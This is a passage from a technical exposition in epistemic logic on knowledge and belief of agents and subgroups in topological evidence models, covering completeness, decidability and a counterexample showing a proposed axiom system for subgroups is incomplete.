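| a and b together | {u} | {v_a} | {v_b} |

p is true at v_a and v_b. Each agent has evidence for p that overlaps all their other evidence, so both believe p at every world and know it at v_a and v_b. Together they also have the evidence {u}, which contradicts p, so the pair has no opinion on p. This is the example of the teacher who cancels class unless the day is grey, with u as the grey day, v_a as the rainy one and v_b as the sunny one. The only difference is that Alice also has some evidence for sun and Bob has some for rain.

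The theorem states only weak completeness, but as with group evidence, the argument also proves strong completeness, because all four steps work for infinite sets of formulas.

### Why the logic is decidable

To decide whether a formula is a theorem, the procedure translates it into the language of evidence by replacing B_α and K_α with their definitions, starting with the innermost operators. Searching the canonical model cannot decide this, because the model is infinite.

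A formula and its translation are true at the same worlds of every topological evidence model. By completeness, the formula is a theorem of the logic of knowledge and belief exactly when its translation is a theorem of the logic of evidence, and for that logic we already have a decision procedure. For example, the instance (K_i p ∧ B_A p) → K_A p of weak monotonicity becomes:

(□_i p ∧ [∀]_i ◇_i □_i p ∧ [∀]_A ◇_A □_A p) → (□_A p ∧ [∀]_A ◇_A □_A p)

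The second half of the conclusion repeats one of the premises, and the first half follows from □_i p → □_A p, the monotonicity of soft evidence.

The translation of K_α φ contains φ twice, so the translation of a formula with ten nested K operators contains more than a thousand copies of its innermost part. But the search for a countermodel is limited by the number of different subformulas, and each K adds only a few.

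Combining the two directions between evidence and knowledge also shows that finite pseudo-models are enough to refute any formula that is not a theorem:

1. Suppose φ is not a theorem. By completeness, ¬φ is true somewhere in a topological evidence model, and so is its translation.
2. The translation of ¬φ is therefore consistent in the logic of evidence, so filtration gives a finite pseudo-model for evidence where it is true.
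3. The soft relations of a finite pseudo-model are max-dense, so we can define knowledge and belief arrows on it.
4. The result is a finite pseudo-model for knowledge and belief where ¬φ is true.

If a proposed law for individuals and the whole group does not follow from the ten axioms, some finite diagram of arrows that meets the conditions in the first table is a counterexample to it.

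## Extending the axioms to every subgroup

The ten axioms are complete for a language that describes what each agent knows and what all the agents know together. With three agents a, b and c, this language has no operator for a pair, so it cannot express what a and b would conclude if they met without c.

The full language has K_I and B_I for every group I, which makes seven groups with three agents. Stalnaker's axioms hold for each of them, because a group's evidence has the same structure as an agent's. Baltag and colleagues also generalise the three group axioms to any group I and any group J inside it:

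| Axiom | Formula for J ⊆ I | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Super-introspection | B_J φ → K_I B_J φ | The larger group knows what the smaller one believes |
| Weak monotonicity | (K_J φ ∧ B_I φ) → K_I φ | The smaller group's knowledge becomes the larger group's if the larger group believes it |
| Consistency with distributed knowledge | (⋀ K_J φ_J) → ¬B_I ¬(⋀ φ_J) | The larger group does not believe that the subgroups' pieces of knowledge are not all true |

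In the last axiom, the conjunctions run over all subgroups J of I, including I itself. For three agents, the axiom combines up to seven pieces of knowledge.

Dos Santos Gomes proves all three laws valid. The earlier proofs still work when a subgroup J replaces the single member i, because they rely only on the group's cell lying inside i's cell and on every open set of i being open for the group. Both facts also hold for J.

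### Three investigators and a painting

The case of the missing painting illustrates the laws. The thief is Wendy, but nobody can rule out Wendy, Xavier or Yusuf with certainty, and there are no other suspects. As before, a has a witness who names Yusuf, and b has one witness who names Wendy and another who says it was not Wendy. We now add c, who has a witness who says it was not Yusuf.

| Group | Believes | Knows, given that Wendy did it |
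|---|---|---|
| a | Yusuf did it | nothing |
| b | nothing | nothing |
| c | Yusuf is innocent | Yusuf is innocent |
| a and b | Xavier is innocent | Xavier is innocent |
| a and c | nothing | nothing |
| b and c | Yusuf is innocent | Yusuf is innocent |
| a, b and c | nothing | nothing |

"Nothing" here means nothing except what is true no matter who did it. The trio has no opinion because its evidence contains {Wendy}, {Xavier} and {Yusuf} separately.

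- **Super-introspection.** The trio knows that a and b together believe Xavier innocent, although it does not believe this itself.
- **Weak monotonicity.** The pair a and b knows that Xavier is innocent, and the trio does not, so the law implies that the trio does not believe it. Now suppose that c's witness names Yusuf instead. The trio then has the same evidence as a and b, believes that Xavier is innocent, and knows it. The version for single members could not establish this, because none of the three knows it individually.
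- **Consistency.** Agent c knows that Yusuf is innocent, and a and b together know that Xavier is. Both can be true only if Wendy did it, so the trio cannot believe that Wendy is innocent. The members' individual knowledge would only show that the trio does not believe Yusuf guilty.

### What is known about the full logic

The full logic is sound. It is also decidable, because its formulas translate into the language of group evidence as before. Baltag and colleagues refer at this point to the smaller evidence logic, for single agents and the whole group, but that must be a slip, since the translation needs evidence operators for every group.

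Decidability guarantees a computable axiom system, because we could take every valid formula as an axiom and use the decision procedure to recognise the axioms. But such a system would not help us understand group knowledge. For that we need a short list of schemes from which all the valid formulas follow, and decidability does not guarantee that one exists.

Dos Santos Gomes conjectured in 2025 that Stalnaker's axioms and the three generalised laws are such a list. Later that year, Baltag and colleagues left the search for a complete system as their one open question. Neither the proceedings version, *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models* (2026), nor the abstract of a talk that dos Santos Gomes (2026) gave under the same title in March 2026 announces an answer. The conjecture is false for three or more agents, and the step where the completeness proof fails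 shows why.

### Where the construction fails

Baltag and colleagues note that it is unclear how to rebuild evidence from knowledge and belief arrows for arbitrary subgroups. The difficulty is that their construction leaves the group only one soft arrow, the loop, from each of its maximal worlds. If we do this for every group with more than one member, the groups interfere with each other:

1. Suppose J is part of I and s is maximal for J. Then J's only soft arrow from s is the loop.
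2. By monotonicity of evidence, I's soft arrows are among J's. So I's only soft arrow from s is the loop too.
3. Hence s is maximal for I.

The construction therefore makes every world that is maximal for J maximal for any larger group. This need not hold for real evidence. Suppose there are two worlds, 1 and 2, that no agent can tell apart with certainty. Agents a and c have no soft evidence, b has the soft evidence {1}, and p is true only at 1.

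| Group | Soft arrows from 1 | Soft arrows from 2 | Maximal worlds | Believes p? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and c | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1 and 2 | no |
| a, b and c | 1 | 1, 2 | 1 | yes |

World 2 is maximal for a and c but not for the trio. The construction would delete the pair's arrows between the two worlds, which would also delete the trio's arrow from 2 to 1. World 2 would then be maximal for the trio, so the trio would stop believing p.

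This defect comes only from the construction. The weaker clause that Baltag and colleagues mention would preserve the pair's arrows, because a and c both have knowledge arrows in each direction, and the trio's arrows would then remain too.

### A valid law that the axioms miss

Other pseudo-models are beyond repair. Take two worlds, s and t, with p true only at t:

| From | Knowledge arrows of c, and of a and c together | Knowledge arrows of each of the other five groups |
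|---|---|---|
| s | s, t | s, t |
| t | s, t | t |

Belief arrows lead to both worlds for the groups in the first column and only to t for the rest. All the proposed axioms hold:

- Stalnaker's axioms hold because each knowledge relation is reflexive and transitive, and the belief arrows lead to its final worlds.
- Super-introspection holds because every group has the same beliefs at s and t.
- Weak monotonicity holds because the only knowledge arrows that are not belief arrows are loops.
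- Consistency holds because every group has a knowledge arrow and a belief arrow to t from both worlds.

No evidence could produce this pattern. At t, agent a knows p and so has evidence for it. The pair a and c does not believe p, so it must also have evidence that contradicts a's evidence. The trio also has this conflicting evidence, and its hard evidence does not rule out s, yet it believes p.

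The law behind this argument concerns three nested groups, L ⊆ J ⊆ I:

B_J(B_I K_L φ → K_L φ)

In words, J believes that if the larger group I believes that L knows φ, then L does know φ. To prove it valid in topological evidence models:

1. Let U be the set of worlds where L knows φ. It is open for L, and therefore for J and I.
2. Let V be the set of worlds outside Cl_J(U), where J has true evidence that L does not know φ. It is open for J, and so for I.
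3. The implication B_I K_L φ → K_L φ is true throughout U, because K_L φ is.
4. It is also true throughout V. Since V is open for I and does not overlap U, no world in V belongs to Cl_I(U). But I believes K_L φ only at worlds in Cl_I(U).
5. Any evidence of J that does not overlap U lies inside V. So U ∪ V overlaps all of J's evidence and is a justification for the implication at every world.

In the pseudo-model, let L be a alone, J be a and c, and I be the trio. The trio believes K_a p at both worlds, but K_a p is false at s. The pair has a belief arrow to s, so it does not believe the implication, and the law fails. The proposed axioms all hold in this model, so the law does not follow from them and the system is incomplete. The same model works for more agents if we give every additional group the arrows in the last column.

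The law adds something new only if the three groups all differ. If J = I, it is the familiar principle that J believes its own beliefs to be true. If L = J, it follows from the other axioms:

1. Consistency gives K_J ¬K_J φ → ¬B_I K_J φ, so B_I K_J φ implies ¬K_J ¬K_J φ, which is equivalent to B_J φ.
2. By full belief and introspection, J believes that if it believes φ, it knows φ.
3. Hence J believes B_I K_J φ → K_J φ.

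Three different nested groups require at least three agents, and the language with only single agents and the whole group never contains three nested groups. The law therefore does not conflict with the completeness theorem for that language.

### One new law is not enough

The proof used only the fact that U is open for J. A union of open sets is also open, so the same argument works for a disjunction. If χ is K_L φ ∨ K_M ψ, where L and M are both inside J, then B_J(B_I χ → χ) is valid, and likewise for longer disjunctions. This does not follow from the first law, as a model with three worlds shows:

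| From | a's knowledge arrows | c's knowledge arrows | The trio's knowledge arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | s, u, v | s, u, v | s, u, v |
| u | s, u, v | u | u, v |
| v | v | s, u, v | u, v |

The other four groups have arrows from every world to every world, and each group's belief arrows lead to its maximal worlds. Let p be true only at v and q only at u. Then K_a p is true only at v and K_c q only at u, so the trio believes K_a p ∨ K_c q everywhere. The disjunction is false at s, which a and c together consider possible, so the disjunctive law fails.

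The proposed axioms and the first law hold in this model. The first law could fail only at s, since the trio has a belief loop at u and at v. From s, the trio has belief arrows to u, where a has an arrow back to s, and to v, where c has an arrow back to s. So whatever a knows at u, a also knows at s, and whatever c knows at v, c also knows at s. But the trio has no belief arrow from s to a world where both a and c have arrows back to s.

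The disjunctive laws correspond to the condition that if s is maximal for J, then I has a belief arrow from s to some world w from which every subgroup of J has a knowledge arrow back to s. Evidence with max-dense soft arrows always satisfies this condition. Some soft arrow of I leads from s to a world w that is maximal for I, and this arrow is also a soft arrow of J. Since s is maximal for J, J has a soft arrow from w back to s, and so does every subgroup of J.

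### Why the evidence language escapes

The evidence logic covers every subgroup, and none of these problems arise in its completeness proof. Its pseudo-models already have soft arrows and hard links for every group, so they do not have to be rebuilt before unravelling.

Both new laws are theorems of that logic. The crucial step is that if J has true evidence that L does not know φ, then so does I, and I therefore does not believe that L knows φ:

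□_J ¬K_L φ → ¬B_I K_L φ

No formula in the language of knowledge and belief expresses J's contested evidence. Formulas can only express how that evidence affects what groups know and believe, and the missing axioms must capture all of these effects.

It remains open whether adding the disjunctive laws to the proposed axioms gives a complete system. A completeness proof could try to rebuild evidence from the pseudo-models of the enlarged system. It would have to choose soft arrows for all groups at once, so that larger groups have fewer arrows, every world leads to a maximal one, and the original belief arrows reappear. This might require several copies of each world. To show that the system is incomplete, one would need another formula that is valid for evidence but fails in a pseudo-model satisfying all the laws so far.
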